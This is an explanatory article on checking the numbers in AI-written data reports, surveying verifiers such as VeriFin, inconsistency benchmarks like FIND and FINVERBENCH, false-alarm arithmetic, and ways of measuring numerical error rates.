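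A checker that reuses a formula from the draft will also repeat any mistake in it. If the draft divides the South's fall by the 2025 figure and the checker does the same, both will get 9.0 per cent. A checker that starts from the standard definition of a growth rate, which divides by the starting figure, will get 8.3 per cent and find the error. The checker should also load the original table rather than the writing model's copy, which may have two columns swapped.

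*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, August 2026) describes a checker for answers to questions about American companies' financial filings. The checker works out the formula independently of the answer it is checking. Companies submit the figures in XBRL, a format that labels each one with its concept, period and unit.

For example, to answer a question about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, a language model proposes the items and formula needed. VeriFin accepts the formula only if it comes from the question, the filing's record of which items make up each subtotal, a list of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. Here, operating expenses are research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs. VeriFin takes both figures from the filing and adds $34,550 million to $27,601 million to get $62,151 million.

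A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once, then compares this result with the answer. The two can differ by up to half a unit in the filing's last reported digit, which here is half a million dollars. If VeriFin can't find an approved formula, or a figure for the right period and unit, it gives no verdict. The matching rule suits exact answers but is too strict for prose, where "62.2 billion dollars" would be a fair rounding.

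The researchers compared VeriFin with a model judge on XBRLFiling, a set of 600 questions they made from the annual filings of 28 companies. Qwen3-30B, an open model, wrote the answers.

| Checker | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model judge | 166 | 202 | 87 | 145 | 0 |
| VeriFin | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |

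The judge's rejections in this table follow from its reported accuracy of 51.8 per cent, barely better than chance. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

The test favors VeriFin, because the questions come from the same records of subtotals that it uses to find formulas. On 403 questions from TAT-DQA, an existing set of questions about financial reports, VeriFin again accepted none of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers, while the judge accepted 44. But VeriFin gave no verdict on 82 questions and rejected 73 correct answers.

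VeriFin's advantage over the judge also depends on which model writes the answers. When GPT-5.5 answered the XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer and was 92.7 per cent accurate, compared with 93.8 per cent for VeriFin.

An independent checker won't repeat the draft's mistakes, but it can make its own. Some of VeriFin's wrong rejections came from misreadings. For example, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026, and it confused the value of property before depreciation with its value after.

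### Statements such as "most regions grew"

"Most", "all" and "no" describe how many rows of a table have some property. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write statements that use these words and then write programs to check them. Their STAT-TO-TEXT pipeline, published in September 2026, has a model write 20 statements about a table and then a Python script with one function for each statement. Each function returns true or false and a short reason.

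To write the script, the model receives the statements and column headings but not the values in the cells. It therefore has to write a general test and can't simply copy the expected answer into the program. For "most", the test is

$$\text{most}(R,S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

where $R$ is the set of rows that the statement is about and $S$ the set of rows with the property. For "most regions grew", $R$ contains the North and the South, and only the North grew. One is not more than half of two, so the statement is false.

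A script based only on the headings could get this wrong. The example table also has a row for the total, which grew. If the script treats every row as a region, it will count two out of three as having grown, and the statement will pass the check. Removing the totals first or telling the model about them can prevent this error.

The researchers used 100 invented tables, each with 15 rows. They excluded a table if the model didn't finish its statements, for example because a reasoning model reached its token limit, or if the checking script failed to run. People also checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

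| Model | Tables left | Statements the script found true (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 48.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 71.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 93.8 | 97.5 |

The scores exclude the tables that dropped out, 22 of them for GPT-OSS-20B, so they may be too high if harder tables were more likely to drop out. Software that checks a real report should list a claim as unchecked if the script for that claim crashes, since otherwise the claim will seem to have passed.

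The scripts' verdicts differed from people's on 211 of 2,400 statements, and 172 of these were false alarms, in which the script rejected a true statement. Some scripts treated "most" as "all" and rejected a statement because of a single exception. Others rejected "X or Y" because only one of the two was true. In at least eight cases, a script found no violations but still returned "false".

### Queries compared with model judges

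Running a query takes very little computing. In 2018, AggChecker processed all 392 claims in 128 seconds on a laptop. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of software that checks citations, found that a language model cost about 100 times as much per entry as rule-based tools. Letting the model search for evidence in several steps cost another two to five times as much, without a proportional improvement. Using queries saves less if a model has to write a new one for every claim, but a monthly report can reuse the same queries.

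Some claims require both reading and counting to check. For "most customer reviews are positive", someone has to read the reviews before software can count the positive ones. Lee and colleagues have a model label each review and a query count the labels. The query can stop as soon as the answer is certain, for example when it finds one exception to a claim about "all" reviews. On 32 claims, their system had an F1 score of 0.94, while the best of the other methods they tested, which included a model judge, scored 0.83. With a much weaker model, their system still scored 0.87 and cost one-seventh as much as the best other method.

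A judge can give an opinion on any sentence, but a query works only if the data contain the relevant quantities and the sentence's wording is clear. Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, compared the two approaches on 400 TabFact statements and on SciTab, a set of claims from computer science papers. The results below are for GPT-4o with a basic instruction.

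| Accuracy (%) | TabFact | SciTab |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate verdict | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| Verdict after step-by-step reasoning | 87.8 | 69.2 |
| With SQL queries | 90.0 | 64.1 |
| With Python programs | 90.2 | 63.4 |

Queries and programs did slightly better than reasoning on TabFact but worse on SciTab, where many claims are vague. A program can't test whether an improvement is "significant" unless someone defines the word. These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, so the gaps may be different now.

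The two approaches also miss different errors. In Du and colleagues' tests, models that reasoned in words sometimes mistook a lower error rate for a worse result or failed to check every part of a long claim. Models that used SQL often tested only one part of a complicated claim, and those that used Python made mistakes when they retyped the table into the program. Loading the table from its file prevents these mistakes.

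A false sentence can also pass a query check if the query tests the wrong thing. For "The South made a profit of 171.8 million dollars", a checker might choose `revenue` as the closest available table, get 171.8 and report a match. A judge that reads both the sentence and the query may catch the mismatch between profit and revenue. VeriFin's comparison shows that a judge is less reliable with plausible wrong numbers. It therefore makes sense to use queries to check values and comparisons, and a judge to check the words around them. A small trained judge, such as Yang and colleagues' critic for data referencing errors, could do some of this work with little compute.

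### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if the draft contains few errors. Suppose a report has 200 numbers, of which 4 are wrong. The checker catches 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct numbers. On average it will raise

$$4 \times 0.80 = 3.2 \text{ real alarms}$$

$$196 \times 0.05 = 9.8 \text{ false alarms}$$

This makes 13 alarms, of which about 3 point to real errors. The check also misses about one error. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

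| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original assumptions | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25 |
| The checker catches every error | 4.0 | 9.8 | 29 |
| It wrongly flags only 1 per cent | 3.2 | 2.0 | 62 |
| 40 of the 200 numbers are wrong | 32.0 | 8.0 | 80 |

Catching more errors hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from the 196 correct numbers. The quality of the draft makes the largest difference. Its effect also appears in VeriFin's results on XBRLFiling, where VeriFin rejected 294 answers from Qwen3-30B, 231 of them wrong, and 40 from GPT-5.5, only 3 of them wrong. As models improve, a larger share of a checker's alarms will be false unless the checker improves too.

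A person should therefore check each alarm before anyone changes the text. If software replaced all 13 flagged numbers with its own results, it might correct 3 errors and introduce 10 new ones. Reviewing 13 numbers is still far less work than reviewing 200. It goes faster if each alarm shows the sentence, the query and the result together, so that the reviewer can see whether the query used the wrong year.

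If most alarms turn out to be false, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking, so the causes of false alarms are worth finding. If several come from acceptable rounding, the matching rule needs changing. Some benchmarks also run several independently written queries and take a vote on the result, which can remove errors that only one query makes.

When a check correctly flags a wrong number, the model can often fix it if told the details. In a preliminary test by Hall and colleagues, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3 per cent of its rejected answers when told which figures conflicted, compared with 6.5 per cent when asked only to try again. The two groups contained different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

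Undecidable claims should go in a separate list, and for each one the reviewer should either find the missing data or remove the claim. The 187 numbers that the software did not flag still contain about one error on average. Someone should therefore check by hand the most important figures, such as those in the summary, even if the software did not flag them.

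## Checking a document when the data are missing

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a budget document in which the text gives "free cash" for the 2023 fiscal year as $32,813,163, but the table beside it gives $38,813,163. The figures differ by a single digit, so one is probably a typing error, but a reader who has only this document can't tell which.

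The table gives $38,970,525 for 2022, which would mean that free cash hardly changed in 2023 rather than falling by 15.8 per cent. Both outcomes are plausible, since free cash had risen by more than half the year before. A sentence on another page calling free cash "nearly unchanged" would be only weak evidence for the table, because the sentence's author may have relied on it.

### What the document alone can show

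Without the source data, a checker can still test whether the numbers add up, whether repeated figures agree, and whether the charts match the text. A school enrolment table in another document from the same study lists 180, 1,507, 1,174, 838 and 1,509 pupils in five groups for 2019–20. These add up to 5,208, but the printed total is 5,155. The other three years add up exactly, so the error is in the 2019–20 column and could be in the total or in any of the five groups.

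An error is easier to locate in a table with totals for both rows and columns. A single wrong cell makes one row and one column miss their totals by the same amount, so the cell where they cross is probably wrong, although two wrong totals could produce the same pattern.

Arithmetic can also reveal errors in prose. If a report on the invented company says that the North's revenue grew by 7.4 per cent, from 412.6 to 438.9 million dollars, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, because those revenues give growth of 6.4 per cent.

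Sums of rounded numbers need some tolerance. If a table has $n$ printed parts $p_i$ and a printed total $T$, all rounded to the same unit $u$, then rounding alone can explain a gap of up to

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - T\right| \le \frac{(n+1)\,u}{2}$$

because each part and the total can be off by half a unit. Three shares of 33.3 per cent add up to 99.9, and the gap of 0.1 is within the limit of 0.2. Pupils are whole numbers that nobody needs to round, so the gap of 53 in the enrolment table is a real error.

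### Finding contradictions in text and tables

Lovering and colleagues built FIND, a test of whether models can find such contradictions without being told where to look. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 test documents and 125 development documents, spending about two hours on each, including review. In the test set, 204 of the errors were numeric, such as wrong sums, and the rest were errors of logic or structure, such as a reference to the wrong table.

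Eleven models had to list every inconsistency they could find, with quotations and an explanation. GPT-4.1 judged a response correct if the list included the inserted error. Its judgments agreed almost perfectly with people's on a sample of 200 responses. The table gives the percentage of inserted errors that four of the models found.

| Type of document | Average tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-120b |
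|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employment reports | 10,000 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 28 |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67 | 71 | 49 | 3 |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73 | 61 | 20 | 0 |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52 | 45 | 23 | 1 |
| Local governments' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43 | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| All | 63,000 | 64 | 61 | 39 | 6 |

All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The models generally did worse on longer documents, which suggests checking a long report in sections. But checking only within sections would miss a conflict between a number in the summary and a table 80 pages later, so repeated numbers need a separate check across the whole document.

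The models did far worse on real errors in long tables. Lovering and colleagues also collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found mistakes, mostly in sums. The best models found only 7 to 11 per cent of these mistakes. Ordinary software can add up a long column perfectly, so there is little reason to have a model check the sums by reading.

GPT-5 also reported problems that nobody had inserted. Experts reviewed its findings on a sample of the FIND documents and judged 52.5 per cent to be real inconsistencies. They had agreed on only 58.8 per cent of the findings before discussing them, so specialists can disagree about what counts as an inconsistency. In 50 research papers on language processing, 136 of GPT-5's 196 findings were real.

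That last result shows how hard such cases can be to judge. Dividing 136 by 196 gives 69.4 per cent, but the paper reports 72.1 per cent for one half of the sample and 70.1 per cent for the other, and the overall rate should fall between those two rates. One of the numbers may be wrong, or the researchers may have calculated a rate for each paper and averaged them.

### Choosing an answer and noticing a conflict

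FIND doesn't cover charts or other figures. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 384 inconsistencies that reviewers noticed in 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It uses rejected or withdrawn papers because authors usually fix such problems before publication. The inconsistencies involve text, figures, tables and equations, and people confirmed each one.

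The researchers turned the conflicts into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models had to identify the inconsistency, choose a way to fix it, or match a figure or table with the one it contradicted. GPT-5 with high reasoning did best of 21 models, averaging 53.9 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.8. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

GPT-5 correctly identified the inconsistency 63.8 per cent of the time when given only the relevant excerpts, 58.1 per cent with the full page and 46.9 per cent with the whole paper.

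Even the whole-paper questions are much easier than ordinary proofreading. Each question indicates that a conflict exists and gives four options, one of which describes it, so the model can check each option against the paper and reject those that don't fit. A proofreader has to decide which of many figures to compare with which of many sentences, without knowing whether any of them conflict.

The wording of the options can also give away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6 per cent of the time without seeing the paper. Selch and colleagues therefore rewrote the options in a uniform, structured format for the main test, and the model's score without the paper fell to 34.0 per cent. Eight experienced researchers who hadn't seen the paper scored only 27.5 per cent on a sample of the original options, so people apparently couldn't use these clues. The researchers scored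 77.5 per cent when given the relevant excerpts.

In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave models none of this help. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 31 complete manuscripts without being told that anything was wrong. Each manuscript contained a conflict from PRISMM-Bench. In one, a diagram shows a photograph going into a system, but its caption describes the input as text.

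Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6 per cent mentioned the flawed figure, but two model judges accepted only 3.3 per cent as identifying the conflict. Even that may be too high, because when two of the researchers checked 19 of the accepted reviews, both confirmed only 10. The models also mentioned flawed figures only slightly more often than similar figures nearby (57.9 per cent compared with 53.6 per cent). If a model's review discusses a chart in detail, that is therefore poor evidence that the model compared the chart with the text.

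The researchers then tested different kinds of help, with 186 new reviews for each.

| What the model received | Reviews that identified the conflict (%) |
|---|---:|
| The paper and a neutral request for a review | 4.3 |
| Also an instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0 |
| Also the name of the flawed figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4 |
| Both the name and the instruction | 17.2 |
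| A shortlist of three figures that the model had chosen itself | 4.8 |

Naming the figure was the only change that made a clear difference. The small gain from the instruction could be due to chance. The shortlist failed partly because the models chose the figures most central to the paper's argument, and these included the flawed figure only 34 per cent of the time. For a report with six charts, this suggests making six requests, each naming one chart, instead of asking once whether everything is consistent.

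That approach may produce many false alarms, though. Naming the figure raised the share of reviews that expressed some concern about it from 19.9 to 82.3 per cent, four times the share that identified the known conflict. Some of those concerns may have been justified, but somebody would have to read them all. Zhang and colleagues didn't test separate requests for every figure in a paper.

The model also needs images of the figures. In 20 of the manuscripts, the only evidence of the conflict was in the drawing, such as the height of a bar. None of the 120 reviews based on the text alone identified these conflicts. When the model was given the pages as images and the figure was named, 15.8 per cent of reviews did.

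A model may not find the faulty sentence even when it has the right figure and passage. In *THEMIS*, a test on fraud in scientific papers, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took figures and related text from 150 papers and changed a number or reversed a trend in the text. Sixteen models answered 300 questions about whether the text and figure disagreed, and had to locate and correct any error.

OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate at judging whether there was a conflict, at 66.3 per cent, but scored only 32.2 out of 100 for locating it. GPT-5 was 60.7 per cent accurate and scored 27.4 for location. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at locating conflicts, with 37.3, but its judgments were only 44.7 per cent accurate. The two scores use different measures, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, a model's judgment that the text and chart disagree isn't enough to show an editor what to change.

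### When models call everything an error

A checker must also avoid flagging correct documents, because a model that flags every document catches every mistake but is useless. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) uses the term *calibration* to describe how readily a model calls something an error.

Panda built 1,985 cases from the annual filings of 43 large American companies. In 43 cases the financial statements were consistent, and each of the others contained one altered number. The alterations came in six main sizes, from 0.5 to 20 per cent of the original value. Some broke a sum within one statement, and others made two statements inconsistent, for example in their figures for year-end cash.

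A program that checked 15 accounting relationships found 52.8 per cent of the errors and raised no false alarms. It found every conflict between statements but only 31 per cent of the errors in sums. Whether it caught an error depended on whether the number Panda had changed was part of one of those 15 relationships. If it was, the program could catch a change as small as 0.5 per cent.

Adding 15 more relationships raised the program's detection rate to 100 per cent, but the program then flagged every correct set of statements too. The added relationships treated incomplete lists as complete. One counted investment in buildings and equipment as the only item in a company's investing cash flow, although companies also buy and sell other businesses.

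Panda tested language models on 105 cases, 43 of them correct, and gave the models instructions that listed common relationships to check. Most of the models made the same mistake. The table covers one complete run for each of 14 models.

| Checker | Errors found (%) | Correct statements flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
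| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Seven other models, each | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every case as an error. Each was right in 59 per cent of cases only because 59 per cent of them contained an error.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get 18.2 billion dollars, then reported a conflict with total current assets of 35.0 billion. The other 16.8 billion was in items the simplified statement left out. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the figures did differ, but for a legitimate reason of this kind.

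The instructions probably encouraged this mistake, because they listed simple sums without warning that some items might be missing. The table therefore shows what can happen with a careless checklist, and it isn't a ranking of the models. It would be better to tell the model to check a sum only if the table shows every part of it. Panda wrote instructions like this but didn't compare them across the models.

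Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to a flaw in the test. An altered value such as 534.66 million stood out in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered values, the model found 79.0 per cent of the errors, again with no false alarms. The test had only 43 correct statements, so the model's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

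In 119 of the 1,985 cases, the altered number was in a field that the formatted statement didn't show, so a model couldn't detect the change. Panda relabelled these cases "not enough information", much like claims that can't be decided from the source data, and left them out of the models' scores.

### A procedure in four steps

The quickest and most reliable checks should come first, so that people spend their time on problems that software can't resolve. The next table shows which step would catch each of several errors in an otherwise correct report on the invented company.

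| Error in the report | Step that catches it |
|---|---|
| The table gives total revenue for 2025 as 617.0 million dollars. | 1. Arithmetic |
| The prose gives the North's share of 2025 revenue as 73.2 per cent. | 1. Arithmetic |
| The summary gives the South's 2025 revenue as 187.3 million, and the table gives 171.8. | 2. Repeated figures |
| The text says that revenue in the South fell, but the chart shows a rise. | 3. Chart against text |
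| The text blames the South's fall on a lost customer, without evidence. | 4. Human review |

Software recalculates every total, share and growth rate whose parts are in the document. When a sum fails, the first check is for a missing part. Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, examined 104,408 totals in the annual reports of 200 American companies. Only 89.8 per cent added up, even after allowing for rounding and for lines that the companies had split into smaller parts. Of the totals that had a number for every part, 98.7 per cent added up. Most of the failed sums therefore came from blanks, and treating every failure as a wrong number would have produced thousands of false alarms.

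**Repeated figures.** The next step is to find every place where the document gives the same quantity and compare the values. This catches the free-cash error, which can't be found by checking sums. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes an early system that matched figures in the text of German financial reports with those in the balance sheet, then compared their values, units and scale.

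Deciding which values should match is harder than comparing them. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies Chinese financial documents, where more than a fifth of numerical facts appear more than once. Its share prospectuses contain an average of 4,546 numbers in tables, which gives about 10 million possible pairs, far too many for a large model to read one by one.

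Their system first uses a small model to represent what each number means in its table, and keeps only pairs of numbers with similar meanings. A larger model then decides whether the two numbers in each remaining pair describe the same fact. The researchers hide the values from this second model because it could otherwise learn to match numbers just because they are equal, and would then miss the pairs that reveal an error.

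With a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model in the second stage, the system achieved F1 scores between 87.0 and 90.8 on three types of document. It took 41 seconds per document, while comparing every pair with the larger model would have taken an estimated 13 days. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.4 without special training, compared with 91.2 for the trained model. These scores measure how well the system matches numbers, and Pang and colleagues didn't report how many errors it found. The system also covers only tables, so the prose needs a separate check.

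Two figures with the same label can differ without either being wrong. In its 2021 report, Apple gave "other" financing cash flow for 2020 as −126 million dollars, but in its 2022 report it gave 754 million for the same period. Martin explains that Apple had moved 880 million dollars from the sale of shares into "other", which accounts for the difference. A report that used both figures would appear to contradict itself.

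To compare a chart with the text, the checker should find every sentence that refers to that chart, then check names, periods, units and directions of change before values. If the chart has no printed values, the checker has to estimate them, so it can reliably detect only fairly large differences. A model should quote the sentence and name the bar or line that contradicts it, so a person can quickly confirm or dismiss the finding.

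A second pass can find contradictions that the first missed. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, removed the sentences a model had flagged and had it search the rest, repeating this until it found nothing more. The model then reviewed the whole list and kept the sentences it still classified as inconsistent. This helped both GPT-4o and a Llama model identify the inconsistent sentences in documents that averaged about 38 sentences. Later passes can't check the other numbers in a removed sentence, so a person should still read the flagged sentences in full.

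**Human review.** A person then has to settle the contradictions, usually by asking the author or finding the original data, starting with those that affect the report's main conclusions. Changing the text's $32,813,163 to match the table would make the budget document consistent, but if the text was right, the document would give the wrong figure twice. If nobody can find the source, the reviewer should remove the figure or note that the report's sources disagree. After each correction, software should repeat the arithmetic to catch totals and growth rates that are out of date.

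## Measuring how often a system gets its numbers wrong

Checking a single document shows which of its numbers need correcting, but choosing between two systems, or deciding whether one is good enough to use, requires an error rate. That rate depends heavily on how the evaluator counts.

Suppose a system writes ten reports on the invented company, each with 30 numbers. Nine have no wrong numbers, but in the tenth the model misreads a column and gets six wrong. The system has then got 2 per cent of its numbers wrong, and 10 per cent of its reports contain an error. An editor who has to correct the numbers will care more about the first figure, and a reader who receives one report will care more about the second.

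### Choices that change the error rate

The matching rule can matter as much as the unit, because the same number can pass under one tolerance and fail under another. So two published error rates are hard to compare unless both evaluators used the same rule.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated errors. If a report misstates the South's revenue in five sentences because of a single mistake, they can count five wrong numbers or one mistake. Counting every wrong number describes the document better, but counting mistakes is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

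Omitted figures are easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to mark as wrong. Yang and colleagues count both omitted and miscopied values as errors. An evaluator who counts only wrong numbers will favour a system that writes few numbers, since a report with no figures would get a perfect score. Listing in advance the figures that each report must contain, and counting the missing ones separately, avoids this.

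### Converting between errors per number and errors per report

If each number has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the share $P$ of reports with at least one error among $n$ numbers is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

For example, if 38.5 per cent of reports contain at least one error and each has 30 numbers, then the error rate per number is $p = 1 - 0.615^{1/30}$, or about 1.6 per cent. The next table converts error rates per number into the share of reports with at least one error.

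| Numbers that are wrong (%) | Reports of 10 numbers with an error (%) | Reports of 30 numbers (%) | Reports of 100 numbers (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 26 | 63 |
| 5 | 40 | 79 | 99 |

A system that gets 99 per cent of its numbers right will therefore make a mistake in most reports with 100 numbers.

Errors often come in groups, as they do with repeated rewrites. If every faulty report in the 38.5 per cent example had exactly one wrong number, the rate per number would be 1.3 per cent. If faulty reports had five wrong numbers on average, it would be 6.4 per cent. Converting between the rate per report and the rate per number therefore gives only a rough guide, and it is better to record both.

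### Why similarity scores miss wrong numbers

For years, researchers mostly graded generated text by its similarity to human-written text. This works badly for numbers. Suppose the human version is "Revenue in the South fell by 8.3 per cent to 171.8 million dollars in 2025." A copy that changes 171.8 to 187.3 still shares 14 of its 15 words with the original. The sentence "The South took in 171.8 million dollars in 2025, down 8.3 per cent" is correct but shares only 11 of its 13 words, so a simple count of shared words gives a higher score to the wrong sentence.

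Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, scored two descriptions of a table showing that an added feature improved two language models on every test. One description was correct, and the other said the feature had made both models significantly worse. On BLEU, the usual measure of shared wording, the correct description scored 11.65 and the false one 12.18. The false description also scored better on three of the four other measures, including some that compare meanings as well as words.

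### Counting errors by hand

A more reliable method is to have people mark every error. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a procedure for this. Thomson and Reiter tried it on 21 basketball stories, averaging 289 words, by three early neural systems.

Three paid annotators read each story and marked wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, phrases that were misleading in context, statements they couldn't check, and any other errors. In a made-up example, a story says a team "out-scored" its opponents 59–42 in the first half, when it had trailed 46–52. That counts as two wrong numbers and one wrong word. The final list of errors followed the majority of the annotators.

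To qualify, annotators had to find at least 70 per cent of the known errors in a sample text. Of the 18 people who took the test, 4 passed and 10 made no effort at all. Using three annotators also helped, since one of the three had marked nothing for 42 of the 184 number errors on the final list, usually because that person had missed the error.

Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a story says that Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter choose the correction with the fewest changes, so they would mark a name error and no number errors. Anyone measuring numerical accuracy should still count this error, because the sentence gives the wrong figures for Williams.

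They also judged accuracy against the real world rather than the data given to the system, so a lucky guess about a team's next opponent would count as correct. In a report meant to describe a particular table, such a guess should count as unsupported.

The stories contained 418 errors, or about 20 each. Thomson and Reiter estimate that sports stories must average fewer than one error to be publishable, and preferably no more than 0.1, while medical reports that support clinical decisions would have to average fewer than 0.001. Checking a story cost about 30 dollars and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

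In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) looked for a cheaper checking method by inviting other teams to submit their own, and compared the submissions with the human procedure on 30 new stories. The best automatic method found 78 per cent of the number errors, and 75 per cent of the number errors it reported were real. The best method overall, in which software highlighted suspicious passages for one person to review, found 86 per cent of the number errors, and 88 per cent of the errors it reported were real.

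Every automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test. Only 27 of these were simple mistakes, such as a statistic credited to the wrong player. Most of the others involved comparisons (one story had a team "out-scoring" another 28–28), groups of players, or data from outside the game. As systems stop making simple mistakes, errors like these could make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and automatic scores may then overstate a system's accuracy.

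### Numerical accuracy in T2R-Bench

Human checking is too slow for thousands of long reports, so *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses programs written by language models instead. The test has 910 report topics based on 457 real tables from industry and government. Its numerical accuracy score works as follows.

1. Software finds the sentences in a report that contain digits.
2. A model turns each group of such sentences into a question, such as "How much revenue did the South take in during 2025?"
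3. Three models that specialise in code each write a Python program to answer the question from the table.
4. If at least two of the three answers agree, that answer becomes the standard.
5. A model compares it with the report's sentence and gives a score from 0 to 1.

The test discards a claim when the programs fail or disagree. Programs are more likely to disagree about difficult calculations, which report writers are also likely to get wrong, so the remaining claims may be easier than average. The voting instructions also discard any answer of zero, which usually means the search failed. But if a report says a factory had 12 accidents in March when it had none, the right answer is zero, so the test doesn't count the error.

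The table below shows the numerical accuracy of three of the 25 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Single tables | Several tables | Complex headings | Extremely large tables | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 28.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 27.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.1 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 18.6 | 42.3 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the other four scores, so extremely large tables count for a quarter of it although they make up only 8 per cent of the tables. These large tables average nearly 12 million cells, and the researchers cut off whatever didn't fit into a model's input, so the models often had to write about data they had not received. For someone with small, simple tables, the first column is the most relevant.

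An overall quality score would have hidden these problems. When a model judged qualities such as reasoning, style and completeness, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.5 out of 100, which was 36 points above its numerical accuracy.

The scoring method also makes mistakes. On 50 topics, the automatic method gave reports written by experts an average of 89.3 across all the test's criteria, while human evaluators gave them 96.5. Part of any system's shortfall from 100 therefore comes from scoring errors.

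### MM-ReportBench

Lin and Tang published MM-ReportBench in November 2026. Unlike T2R-Bench, it covers charts, and it is the most complete test so far of whether a report's prose and charts agree with the data and with each other. It has 386 tasks based on 185 tables from finance, manufacturing, healthcare, education, retail and IT operations. A system receives the tables and a topic, and writes a report of up to 4,096 tokens with up to eight charts.

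Three models write database queries for each numeric claim in the prose. The claim counts as verified if at least two of the queries agree within 1 per cent. The numerical score is the share of claims verified, so a correct claim apparently lowers the score if the queries disagree. T2R-Bench would leave that claim out, so the two scores are hard to compare even though the methods look alike.

For charts, one model extracts the plotted values and a query calculates what they should be. A chart fails if more than 5 per cent of its points are off by more than 1 per cent, or by more than 2 percentage points for proportions. One wrong bar is therefore enough to fail a chart with four bars. A correct chart can fail if the model misreads it. The test uses the chart's original specification instead when the extracting model has low confidence, but the specification would be the better choice whenever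 it is available.

The test measures agreement between prose and charts with two scores. *Cross-modal reference consistency* (CMRC) covers the set $R$ of sentences that refer to a chart, and *narrative alignment* (NRA) covers the set $C$ of charts:

$$\text{CMRC} = \frac{100}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}s(r) \qquad\qquad \text{NRA} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}t(c)$$

A sentence's score $s(r)$ is 1 if the chart exists and the sentence's numbers, trend and labels match it, 0.5 if there is only a minor error, and 0 if the chart is missing or contradicts the main claim. A chart's score $t(c)$ is 1 if the text explains it correctly and uses it to support the section's argument, 0.5 if the explanation is incomplete, and 0 if the explanation is missing or contradicts the chart. The final consistency score is the average of CMRC and NRA.

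Suppose a report on the invented company has two charts and four sentences that refer to the first one. Three of the sentences are correct and the fourth has a small numerical error, which counts as half correct, so CMRC is 100 × 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5. The text explains the first chart well but never mentions the second, so NRA is 50. The consistency score is the average of the two, 68.75. Both scores are needed to detect the wrong number and the ignored chart.

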